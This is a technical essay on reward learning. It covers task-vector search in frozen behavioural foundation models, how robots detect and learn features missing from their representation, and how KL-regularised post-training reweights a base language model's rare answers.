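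### Better policies inside the same frozen model

Searching for task vectors by trial and error shows more directly what a frozen agent can do. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* does this with two methods, LoLA and the previously mentioned ReLA. Both start from the least-squares task vector and leave the pretrained policy network unchanged, so any improvement comes from a policy the agent already had.

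ReLA deals with the part of the reward that the features cannot express. If $z_r$ is the least-squares task vector, the value of any policy $\pi_z$ splits into two parts:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\phi^\top z_r}(s,a)$$

ReLA estimates value as the sum of two parts. The pretrained successor features supply the first. ReLA trains a small network on new experience to estimate the second, which is the value of the leftover reward, $r - \phi^\top z_r$. It then adjusts the task vector to increase the total. The small network has two layers of 64 units, compared with layers of 1,024 units for a value network trained from scratch.

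LoLA tries several task vectors close to the current one, without training an extra network. It runs each vector from the same starting state for 50 to 250 steps and scores it by adding the rewards from those steps to the pretrained estimate of the value of everything after them. It then moves towards the vectors that scored better than the others. To start each trial from the same state, LoLA must reset the environment, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

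The experiments covered 64 tasks, 45 of them with a simulated humanoid. After 200 episodes, the methods improved on the original policies by 10–40%. LoLA gained about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on the humanoid in only 20 episodes. Its performance rose almost steadily, while ReLA's fell sharply at first in the PointMass maze.

Updating the whole policy network worked worse in these experiments. Performance dropped at the start, and the humanoid agents lost their skills within a few updates and did not recover quickly. Fine-tuning succeeded in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, but their agents kept training on the old recordings, while the agents here learned only from new experience. Whether fine-tuning adds behaviours or destroys them depends partly on the data it uses.

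Another experiment in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* comes close to separating the causes of failure. The researchers froze the policy network and used a value network, trained from scratch for three million steps, to search for a task vector. They ran the search with the true reward and with the agent's fitted version of it. If pretraining were perfect, searching the recorded data with the fitted reward would gain nothing, because that reward lies in the span.

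For two of the three kinds of agent, however, this search improved performance by roughly 10–15%. These agents had not fully learned to optimise rewards inside their span. Searching with the true reward consistently did better than searching with the fitted one. The fitted reward had therefore lost something important about the task, but the frozen agent already had a policy that suited the true reward better than the one found with the fitted reward.

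### Choosing a task vector by its effect on behaviour

Trial and error takes time and can be risky on a real robot. Tu and colleagues developed a method called BLS, for "beyond least squares", that improves the task vector without any new experience. They begin with a bound on how much an agent loses by optimising a fitted reward $\hat r$ instead of the true reward $r$:

$$J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi_{\hat r}) \;\le\; \|\Delta M\|_1 \,\|\Delta r\|_\infty$$

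Here $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ are the best policies for $r$ and $\hat r$, and $\|\Delta r\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error, written $\varepsilon$ earlier. $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is the sum over states of the difference in discounted time the two policies spend there, for the starting state that makes this sum largest. As in the earlier proof, $\pi_{\hat r}$ does at least as well as $\pi_r$ under the fitted reward, so any loss must come from reward errors in states where the two policies spend different amounts of time.

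Since $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, this bound is never looser than the earlier one, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and can be much tighter. In the four-room example, the earlier bound allowed a loss of 40 for the task vector (1, −1). The new bound is zero because that vector sends the agent to room A, as an optimal policy would.

An agent cannot compute $\Delta M$ without knowing the optimal policy, so BLS relies on a rule of thumb: good policies spend most of their time in high-reward states, so the fitted reward should at least rank those states above the rest. The method divides sampled states into a high-reward group $G$ and a low-reward group $N$, then minimises

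$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top z_{\mathrm{LS}}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term mainly raises the lowest fitted rewards in $G$, and the second lowers the highest ones in $N$. The last term keeps the fitted reward close to the least-squares solution $z_{\mathrm{LS}}$. The optimisation takes 500 steps, or about a second on one graphics card.

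Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench, a set of maze and robot-arm tasks that reward only success. BLS raised average success across five kinds of pretrained features to 35.1%, from 28.7% with least squares. After 20 episodes per task, ReLA and LoLA reached 20.8% and 27.7%, which is below their starting point. Both methods learn from the rewards they encounter, so they have little to learn from when the agent seldom succeeds in those 20 episodes.

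The clearest result comes from a maze experiment that varied the number of HILP features, which place two states further apart the longer it takes to get from one to the other. With 50 features, least squares succeeded 74% of the time. With 500, it succeeded only 9% of the time, while BLS succeeded 80% of the time with the same features and policies. Someone who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that the pretrained model could not do the task.

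The gains were smaller where rewards were more frequent. On 20 tasks with the same four bodies that Yang and colleagues used, the average score across four kinds of features rose from 563 to 619, and scores improved on 18 tasks. On HumEnv, a benchmark for the simulated humanoid, BLS improved scores on 42 of 45 tasks. The average score over five separately pretrained agents rose from 50% to 65% of an expert's.

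A good starting vector can matter more than refining it. When the humanoid had to reach one of 50 target poses, least squares succeeded 14% of the time. Using the target pose's backward features as the task vector raised this to 50%, and refining that vector with BLS added less than two percentage points.

BLS cannot help if no task vector ranks the good states above the bad ones. The four-room example shows this. With rooms A and B in $G$ and C and D in $N$, the first two terms simplify to

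$$\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{-z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{-z_2}\right)$$

BLS keeps the length of $z$ fixed, so this expression is lowest when the two weights are equal in size, whatever their signs. The least-squares direction (1, 1) is already at a minimum, so BLS stays there and the agent still goes to room C. The vector (1, −1) leads to a good room, but its loss is the same, so BLS does not move to it.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* introduces ZOL, a method that also takes behaviour into account when choosing a task vector. ZOL uses the forward-backward networks to estimate where each candidate vector's policy would go, then gives more weight to the rewards in those places. In a small test, the recorded data covered the inner part of a ring much more densely than the outer part. The standard formula blurred rewards shaped like a square, a cross and two circles, whereas ZOL recovered their outlines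 from the same features. The benefit on harder tasks is less certain. On OGBench, the paper reports a rise in average success from 45% to 47%, but Tu and colleagues found a fall from 40.8% to 40.2%.

### Learning the reward during the task

These methods mostly assume that someone has already labelled thousands of states with rewards. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent needs far fewer labels if it collects them as it acts. The method, OpTI-BFM, fits a task vector to the rewards received so far and tracks which other vectors are still plausible. At each step, it picks the vector that would earn the most under the most favourable plausible reward. The agent then goes where it predicts high reward, so it soon finds out if the prediction is wrong.

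Rupf and colleagues analyse a version that changes the task vector only between episodes. They prove that its total loss over $n$ episodes grows roughly as $d\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and a reward that is linear in the features, apart from random noise.

On 12 tasks with Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, OpTI-BFM matched a least-squares fit to 50,000 labelled states within five episodes, or about 5,000 steps. Fixing a shortage of reward labels thus takes fairly little interaction. But the experiment does not test whether the features are adequate, since both methods fit a linear reward to the same features. OpTI-BFM also needs a numerical reward at every step, so it cannot learn from preference comparisons alone.

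### How many of the failures are limits of expression?

Several of these papers tested frozen agents on the same tasks as Yang and colleagues, so we can check whether fine-tuning reached scores that no frozen agent did. On 10 of the 16 tasks, including all four Cheetah tasks and all four PointMass goals, at least one frozen agent matched or beat the fine-tuned agent from the main experiment. On the bottom-right PointMass goal, the fine-tuned agent scored 6 and a frozen agent with BLS scored 565. The table shows the other six tasks.

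| Task | Fine-tuned on comparisons | Best frozen agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walk | 962 | 943 |
| Walker, run | 504 | 481 |
| Quadruped, stand | 991 | 974 |
| Quadruped, jump | 862 | 825 |
| Quadruped, run | 590 | 508 |
| Quadruped, walk | 944 | 653 |

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* reports the frozen score for Walker's run task, from a test of LoLA, and Tu and colleagues report the others. Frozen agents scored within 5% of the fine-tuned score on four of these tasks, leaving two clear shortfalls among the 16.

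This count favours frozen agents because it uses the best result from several models, and those models received true rewards instead of comparisons. No single frozen agent did this well on every task. The tasks also reward ordinary things such as speed, posture and position, so the results provide little evidence about goals like quiet footsteps. Still, for tasks of this kind, most failures of frozen search seem to come from a poor task vector or from the particular pretrained model used.

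Scores can vary widely between pretrained models. Frozen forward-backward agents given the true rewards averaged 386 on the four Cheetah tasks in the paper by Yang and colleagues, 459 in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* and 624 in the experiments by Tu and colleagues. This 238-point range is larger than the 198 points that Yang and colleagues gained on Cheetah by fine-tuning, so another round of pretraining might have helped as much as fine-tuning did.

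Limited features may still have contributed. When Yang and colleagues fitted the true rewards to their frozen features, the average squared error for Quadruped's walk was 0.052, or a typical error of about 0.23 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Only the two Cheetah walking tasks had larger errors, and all three tasks gained more than 250 points from fine-tuning. But other frozen agents scored above 980 on both Cheetah tasks, so better-fitting features or better pretraining would have been enough there without fine-tuning.

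Quadruped's walk is the best candidate for a behaviour that the frozen agents lacked. The recordings were good enough for the fine-tuned agent to learn to score 944. The fitted reward is unlikely to be the whole problem, because ReLA and LoLA learn from the true reward and still raised a frozen agent's score on this task only from 380 to 417 and 414 in the tests in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*. These searches may all have missed a better task vector, but more likely pretraining never produced a policy that walks as well as the fine-tuned agent.

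## Detecting and teaching a feature the learner lacks

Pretrained features cover the goals in those experiments fairly well, but in a home or factory, a person may care about something that none of the features represent. A robot that is programmed to treat its features as complete will then wrongly attribute the person's feedback to the features it has. Researchers working with robot arms have developed ways to detect this problem and teach the robot the missing feature.

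### Corrections that no available reward explains

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away because it comes too close to her. The robot has a feature for the arm's height above the table but none for its distance from people, and her push happens to lower the arm a little. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the arm closer to the table.

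Their method looks at the effort behind the push. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push would be a wasteful way to get that result. Ideally, the robot would test the push against every possible set of weights, but this is too slow to do while the arm is moving. Instead, it works out how much the push changes each known feature and finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same change. It then compares $u^*$ with the actual push $u$:

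$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\hat\beta$ estimates how rational the push would be if the person cared only about the known features. Suppose a push has two dimensions and height is the only known feature. A push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways has a squared size of 1.04, compared with 1 for the most efficient push, so $\hat\beta$ is 25. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways has a squared size of 10, so $\hat\beta$ is 0.11.

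The robot next converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. For this, the researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded which values of $\hat\beta$ were typical of relevant and irrelevant ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability for a new push. Finally, the robot updates its weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, q \left(\Phi_{\text{corrected}} - \Phi_{\text{original}}\right)$$

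The two $\Phi$ terms are the path's summed features after and before the push, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The sign is negative because these weights measure cost instead of reward. The factor $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probability that the push was relevant. At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary update, and at $q = 0$ the push does not change the weights.

In recordings from 12 people, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher for relevant pushes. Irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them. Another 12 people then corrected a robot that was carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method kept its path significantly closer to the ideal one than the ordinary update did (p = 0.001). The two methods did equally well when the robot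 had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method.

However, a robot that ignores a push it can't explain will still come too close to the woman next time. The method also relies on the force and direction of the push, which a choice between two clips doesn't have. Choosing either clip takes the same effort, so a learner that receives only comparisons has to look for a pattern across many answers.

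### Noisy judges and missing features

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief about the weights and about $\beta$, which now describes how reliably the person acts on those weights. If no weights explain what the person does, the most probable $\beta$ is low, but it would also be low if the person were clumsy or distracted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that it needs much more input to discover that no single set of weights explains everything.

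The same confusion arises with comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model has no separate noise parameter, because halving every weight has the same effect as making the judge less reliable. When the features are inadequate, the fitted weights are often smaller, as they would be if the judge were choosing partly at random.

The four-room example shows why overall accuracy can hide the problem. The user always prefers room A or B to room C or D. Suppose she answers 100 questions, 90 with D as the alternative and 10 with C. Each group is split equally between A and B. The earlier fit to this mix gave both features a weight of 2.20.

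| Comparison | Questions | Times she picks A or B | Times the fitted reward predicts A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B against D | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| A or B against C | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The fitted reward gives a 90% probability that she picks A or B over D, and the same probability that she picks C over A or B. It therefore predicts that she will pick the room with the higher fitted reward 90 times out of 100, and she does so exactly 90 times. Her total matches that of a noisy judge who makes mistakes 10% of the time, but all ten of her "mistakes" occur in comparisons with room C, whereas a noisy judge would make about nine of them in comparisons with D. If the fitted reward were correct, the chance of her rejecting C all ten times would be one in ten billion.

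Errors that repeat on the same kind of pair are evidence against random labeling error. The simplest check is to ask a person to compare the same two clips several times. If the robot's features are the same for a quiet clip and a loud one, the model predicts even odds, and the chance of ten identical answers is 1 in 512. People may remember their earlier answers, so new clips that show the same difference would make a better test, but someone has to suspect that loudness matters to choose them.

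Repeated errors do not prove that the learner lacks a feature, because the person giving feedback can also make the same mistake every time. A camera angle, for instance, might make one kind of movement look faster than it is. Showing the movement from another angle or asking another person would help rule this out. Even if the person is right, the errors show only that the available rewards do not fit the feedback, not which feature the learner should add.

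### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a robot that can't explain a correction should ask the person about the missing feature. The alternative is to ask for demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network to infer a reward from them. In FERL, when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the person gives the robot several feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach an arm not to carry coffee over a laptop, she places the arm above the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights.

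A network $\phi$ learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace. For an earlier state $s$ and a later state $s'$, training increases

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but it compares how strongly two states show a feature, not how good they are. Training also pushes the starting states of all the traces towards one value and the final states towards another. A trace of 30 states contains 435 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide 4,350. These pairs overlap heavily and carry less information than the same number of independent answers, but the person only has to make ten movements to provide them. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and returns to the original push to work out the feature's weight.

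The researchers tested FERL on a robot arm with three tasks. In each task, the learner lacked one feature: distance from the table, from a laptop or from a person. The baseline, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, trained a reward network on demonstrations of the whole task. This network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more recorded states than FERL's traces. FERL learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, and its reward led to better paths.

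Twelve people new to the method then taught the same three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were far better than random and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features still beat the baseline, which learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and all the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, so the study does not show that people can identify what the robot is missing.

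Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, tested a harder case in which the robot starts with no features. For a reward with three features, an expert gave FERL up to ten traces per feature, plus three demonstrations, while the baseline received up to 30 demonstrations. FERL again came closer to the true reward overall, although the baseline caught up when the reward depended only on height above the table. FERL had no reliable advantage when the novices taught the features. They had taught with a mouse in a simulator, which favoured the baseline, but the result also suggests that errors in several features can add up.

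Some features are easier to teach than others. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table or the laptop, but a penalty for passing between two objects needed more. People might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Irrelevant inputs also made training harder. The robot's raw state included both positions and orientations, and these were so correlated that the researchers used only one or the other for each feature.

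A trace can only teach a feature that depends on information in the raw state. For example, an operator who wants quiet footsteps could guide a robot from heavy steps to soft ones, and the network might learn to recognise the speed of the foot just before it lands. But if nothing in the robot's recorded state varied with noise, no number of traces would help, and the robot would need another sensor.

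### A third feature for the four rooms

In the four-room example, three traces are enough to teach the missing feature. The user moves the agent from room C to each of the other rooms, which tells the learner that the feature is strongest in C and equally weak in A, B and D. The ideal result is a feature $\phi_3$ that is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. It is the product of the two original features, so a network that receives those two numbers can learn it. As before, adding this product puts the intended reward in the span:

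$$r = \phi_1 + \phi_2 - 2\phi_3$$

Comparisons can now select this reward. If the user answers with Bradley–Terry noise based on her true rewards, she prefers A to D 73% of the time, which makes the first weight 1. Her choices between B and D make the second weight 1. She also prefers A to C 73% of the time, and since the difference between their fitted rewards is $-w_2 - w_3$, the third weight must be −2. Her choices between B and C give the same third weight. If she never makes a mistake, no finite weights fit her answers best, but any weights that predict all her answers rank A and B above C and D.

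A frozen agent that turns rewards into task vectors by least squares can still choose the wrong room when given the correct reward. Its successor features cover only $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, so it projects the new reward onto those two features. With equal data from each room, it gets (1/3, 1/3) and goes to room C as before. To fix this, the agent could learn successor features for the third feature. It could also use the new reward to score the policies it already has, and would then find that the policy for (1, −1) leads to a good room. The robot arms in the FERL experiments avoided this problem because they planned a new path for each new reward.

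### Asking about features that people neglect

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person demonstrates it poorly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup and concentrates on keeping it upright. Her path passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy to attend to it, and the demonstrations alone don't show which. Their method flags features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if she were controlling them, and the robot then asks for new demonstrations in which she attends to those features.

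A later paper by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Its method sorts candidate features into three groups. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. A language model helps to identify the relevant features from a description of the task. The robot then asks the person to compare two paths, chosen so that the answer should tell it the most about the weights. Since most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

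In simulation, resetting the weights in this way improved the reward of the chosen paths by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with standard active preference learning. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, both the reset and the explanations significantly improved the result, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

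In simulations where one feature was neglected, however, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who judges only the distance to a laptop gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

The human study also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it did not test whether the robot could find them. If the feature a person cares about is not on the candidate list, the method cannot generate questions about it. Better questions can determine the weight of an existing feature, but FERL can create a new feature because it changes the feature map and uses richer input than comparisons.

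### Should representation alignment be a goal of its own?

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that developers should not expect a robot to learn the features people care about as a by-product of learning tasks. They propose making this an explicit objective. If $\phi_H$ is the person's representation and $\phi_R$ the robot's, the robot should maximise

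$$-\min_F \sum_s \left\|F^\top \phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s)\right\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R)$$

The objective's first term measures how well a linear map $F$ can recover the person's features from the robot's. The second penalises every extra dimension, because irrelevant features make false correlations more likely. The map must be linear so that the robot can learn it from little data. Linearity also means that if the person's reward is $\phi_H^\top w$ and recovery is perfect, the reward equals $\phi_R^\top (Fw)$ and so lies in the span of the robot's features.

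In the four rooms, suppose the person's only feature is whether a room is good. The best linear map from the two original features has a total squared error of 4/3. Adding the third feature reduces the error to zero but adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is worthwhile if $\lambda$ is below 4/3. Nobody can write down $\phi_H$ for a real person, and the paper offers no practical way to solve the full problem. Its evidence comes partly from the FERL results, in which taught features had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but noisy taught features had about the same error as raw observations.

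The opposing view is that a large enough learned representation makes hand-taught features unnecessary, because raw observations may already contain everything relevant and a network can extract what it needs from feedback. Mehta and Losey (2022) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They trained a reward network without predefined features to score a person's input above slightly altered versions of it, and to reproduce that person's rankings of the robot's attempts. Using simulated people who taught a real robot arm three tasks, they compared a version that used demonstrations and corrections against FERL and against Coactive, a method that assumes its features are complete.

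| What the robot knew | Result for the reward network |
| --- | --- |
| All the features | Level with both methods on one task, worse than FERL on two and worse than Coactive on one |
| All but one feature | Better than both on two tasks; on the third, better than FERL and level with Coactive |
| No features | Better than both on all three tasks |

FERL did worse here even though it received ten extra traces for each missing feature. This result contradicts the idea that people must teach features separately, at least for simple tasks with two relevant features and simulated teachers. FERL's own experiments showed it beating a baseline that learned only from demonstrations, so the kind of feedback may explain part of the difference in results.

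The network learned its own features from the raw state and used richer feedback than comparisons alone, so its success does not show that comparisons can make up for a missing feature when the representation is frozen. In a separate simulation with six inputs per method, a version trained only on preferences did significantly worse than one that combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward network on comparisons alone, but that network could also change its features.

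A large pretrained representation might already contain the right feature. Language models can suggest plausible candidates from a description of a task, so people don't have to list them. But more features mean more weights to determine and more ways to explain the same few answers. As Bobu and colleagues note, an expressive set of rewards makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some reward in the set will often fit the person's input fairly well even when none of them is what she wants.

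## Language models and the cost of rare behaviours

If a robot's features don't capture noise, a quiet step and a loud one get the same reward whatever weights the robot learns. Language models rarely have such an absolute limit, because they give every possible text some probability, including the text a user wants. The amount of reward, sampling or outside help needed to make that text common varies.

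### Reweighting the base model

Developers usually train a language model to maximise its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. For a given prompt, write $p_0(y)$ for the base model's probability of answer $y$, $q(y)$ for the probability after training, and $R(y)$ for the reward. The best possible $q$ multiplies each base probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

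$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $R(y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum.

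*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The update only reweights. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero, and two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the change as

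$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

A rare answer therefore overtakes a common one when its reward advantage, divided by $\beta$, outweighs the logarithm of how much rarer it was.

Reweighting can still change a model completely. If a developer wants the distribution $t(y)$, the reward $\beta \log \frac{t(y)}{p_0(y)}$ makes that distribution optimal, provided the base model gives some probability to every answer that $t$ includes. In principle, then, a suitable reward can produce any such distribution, whereas a frozen control agent can only represent rewards in the span of its features. But the formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of every answer separately and that each answer's reward is already known, when in practice someone has to find the good answers first.

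### A 20-token answer

Suppose a prompt has one right answer, which is 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the base model gives each right token a probability of one half if the earlier ones are right. The whole answer then has probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If all other answers earn the same lower reward, the right one reaches even odds against all of them combined when its advantage is

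$$\beta \ln\left(2^{20} - 1\right) \approx 20\,\beta\ln 2 \approx 13.9\,\beta$$

The probability changes abruptly around this point. An advantage of $9.3\beta$ makes the answer appear 1% of the time, and $18.5\beta$ makes it appear 99%. If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, $\beta$ has to be about 0.072 for the right answer to appear half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would appear only 2% of the time.

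The reward needed grows slowly with length. A 200-token answer, ten times as long and with the same probability for each token, needs an advantage of $139\beta$. The number of attempts needed to find the answer grows much faster. For an even chance of seeing the answer at least once, a developer has to draw about 727,000 samples if it is 20 tokens long and about $10^{60}$ if it is 200 tokens long.

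Human comparisons are too scarce for such a search. A set of 100,000 pairs drawn from the base model contains 200,000 answers, and the chance that the right one is among them is about 17%. Even if it is, it would probably appear in only one pair.

Checking the answer in parts greatly reduces the search, because the model keeps each correct part and moves on to the next.

| When someone checks | Chance that a part is right | Expected attempts |
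| --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Every 10 tokens | 1 in 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Every 5 tokens | 1 in 32 | 128 |
| Every token | 1 in 2 | 40 |

Preferences can provide similar help if people notice partial success. Suppose each token has only two options and a person prefers the answer with more right tokens. In about seven of eight random pairs, one answer has more right tokens than the other, so she can choose between them. A learner that scores each token separately could work out which ones are right and combine them into an answer that nobody has seen. Raising the probability of each right token from 50% to 96.6% is enough to give the whole answer a 50% chance. Rarity therefore hinders learning most when an almost right answer looks no better than a wrong one, as with a password or the final line of a calculation.

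### Coverage

Chen and colleagues give an exact measure of how well a base model covers good answers. Let $\pi$ be a model that gives good answers. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)} \ge N\right]$$

The profile is the share of $\pi$'s answers that $\pi$ is at least $N$ times more likely to give than the base model, so a lower value means better coverage. If every prompt has one right answer and $\pi$ always gives it, the profile is the share of prompts on which the base model succeeds at most once in $N$ attempts on average. The prompt with the 20-token answer counts as uncovered at $N = 1{,}000$.

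Chen and colleagues prove that when a developer draws about $N$ answers and keeps the best, the result falls short of $\pi$ by an amount of the same order as this share. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of search. Coverage also carries over from the pretraining data. If a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, and the base model fails to cover a share $\varepsilon$ of the data at $N/10$, the search with $N$ samples has an error of at most about $10\varepsilon$.

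Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at the next token. This average doesn't measure coverage directly and can hide what happens to rare answers. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data distribution kept improving, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted success with many samples per prompt better than the divergence did. In further experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to answer length while coverage hardly changed, so a developer who relied on the divergence would have been too pessimistic about long answers.

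KL divergence and coverage failure can differ greatly. Suppose an answer makes up one in a thousand responses in the data distribution. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives the answer zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the model still covers the other 99.9% of responses, so its coverage failure is only 0.1%.

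That low figure doesn't help a user who wants the missing answer. If $\pi$ represents her goal instead of the data distribution, the failure is 100%. A base model can therefore have excellent coverage of what people usually write but no coverage of what a particular person wants.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu call the set of behaviours within a model's practical reach its accessible support. They use this set to distinguish capability elicitation, which is training that makes behaviours already in the set more reliable, from capability creation, which is training that adds new behaviours to it.

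Behaviours fall into four groups according to how readily a language model can produce them. Some are common enough to appear under ordinary sampling, and training only has to make them consistent. Others are rare but turn up in a large sample, so a reward can make them more frequent. A third group depends on a long series of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling seldom completes. To reach these, the model has to generate text differently, for example with search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps. The model cannot produce the fourth group without new information.

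The type of training does not determine whether it elicits existing behaviours or creates new ones. Supervised fine-tuning imitates examples, but examples from a stronger model or a long search may contain behaviours that the base model would practically never produce. Reinforcement learning can discover new strategies, but with a strong KL penalty it may only amplify existing ones. Li and Liu suggest checking whether the base model already succeeds when it gets many more attempts. A large jump in a benchmark score is not enough evidence of a new behaviour, because reweighting the base model's rare successes can produce the same jump.

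The boundary of this set depends on the budget. Sampling 727,000 attempts at a short answer may be feasible with an automatic checker, but a person who spent one minute checking each would need about 12,000 hours. The same training run could therefore count as elicitation for a developer with a checker and creation for one without. Li and Liu accept that the set depends on the base model, the decoding method, the way of judging answers and the budget, so a claim about creation has to state all four. Decoding matters because common settings discard the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible to sample.

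They also link the boundary to the point at which $\beta \log \frac{t(y)}{p_0(y)}$ becomes infinite, which happens when the base model gives a wanted answer zero probability. But the logarithm grows too slowly to mark a practical limit. The 200-token answer needs a reward advantage of only $139\beta$, yet finding it by sampling would take about $10^{60}$ samples, more than any computer could draw.

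### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how the cost of training depends on the base model. They study a simplified language model that chooses each token with probability

$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \propto \exp\left(w^\top \phi(x, y_{1:i})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:i}$ is the answer up to token $i$, and $\phi$ is a frozen feature map. Only the weights $w$ can change. Each prompt has one right answer of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Policy gradient training samples an answer and, if the answer is rewarded, adjusts the weights to make it more likely.

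They assume that some weight vector of length 1 scores each right token at least $\gamma$ above every alternative, as long as the earlier tokens are right. Multiplying this vector by a large number $c$ gives each right token a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-c\gamma}}$$

which approaches 1 as $c$ grows. The frozen features can therefore express the right answer to every prompt. If training fails, the cause is that the model doesn't sample the answer, not that the answer lies outside the span.

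The positive result concerns prompts that the model generating the samples already answers correctly with probability at least $\alpha$. If these make up a reasonable share of all prompts, policy gradient reduces the expected error on them to $\varepsilon$ in roughly $1/(\alpha\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Training can turn a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts into one that appears nearly every time.

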